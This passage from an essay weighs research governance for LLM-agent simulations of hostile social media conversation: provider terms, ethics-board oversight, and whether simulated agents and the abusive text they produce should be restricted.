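OpenAI permits research within its limits and can grant exceptions to specific partners. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards for some uses, and its two named programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences. Social scientists have no equally obvious place to apply.

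*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers in November 2025 and found similar uncertainty. For example, rules against impersonation could affect experiments that use invented personas. The paper proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would allow genuine research on sensitive topics under ethical oversight.

University ethics boards could provide that oversight, but they mainly review research on people. A simulation has no participants, though it does involve annotators and the people who wrote the tweets behind the personas. A board could ask how the team will protect both groups, why the study needs full text, and who will have access to the agents afterwards.

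### Should hostile simulations be restricted?

Lin and colleagues, who built SimSpark, want strict regulation of social simulations. They worry that somebody will release the agents on real platforms to spread propaganda or amplify extreme views. This worry has some force even if most researchers are careful, because others need only one published model to copy.

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* argues that a simulation's value can't be separated from its potential for misuse. This is true of a simulator that predicts which posts cause fights, but much less true of the abusive text that agents write, because many policy studies could be done without it.

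Other researchers think that avoiding the subject also has drawbacks. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) accepts that its findings could help malicious users but calls such research essential for assessing and reducing the risks. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold point out that an equivalent experiment with people would mean telling participants to abuse others or exposing them to abuse, which research ethics normally rules out. They argue that a platform could use agents to test and improve an intervention before any user encounters it.

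Untested moderation can harm real users. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec found that being downvoted can make people behave worse, so a platform that made downvotes more prominent to discourage abuse could end up with more of it.

But a simulation prevents such mistakes only if its agents respond to moderation as people do, and COSMOS, which was built for this purpose, hasn't yet passed that test. Until a simulator does, the benefits to users are mostly hypothetical, while a hostile agent can be misused as soon as somebody publishes it. This is a good reason to restrict the release of agents and abusive text, but not to ban closed simulations, which researchers need to find out whether the agents' responses match people's.
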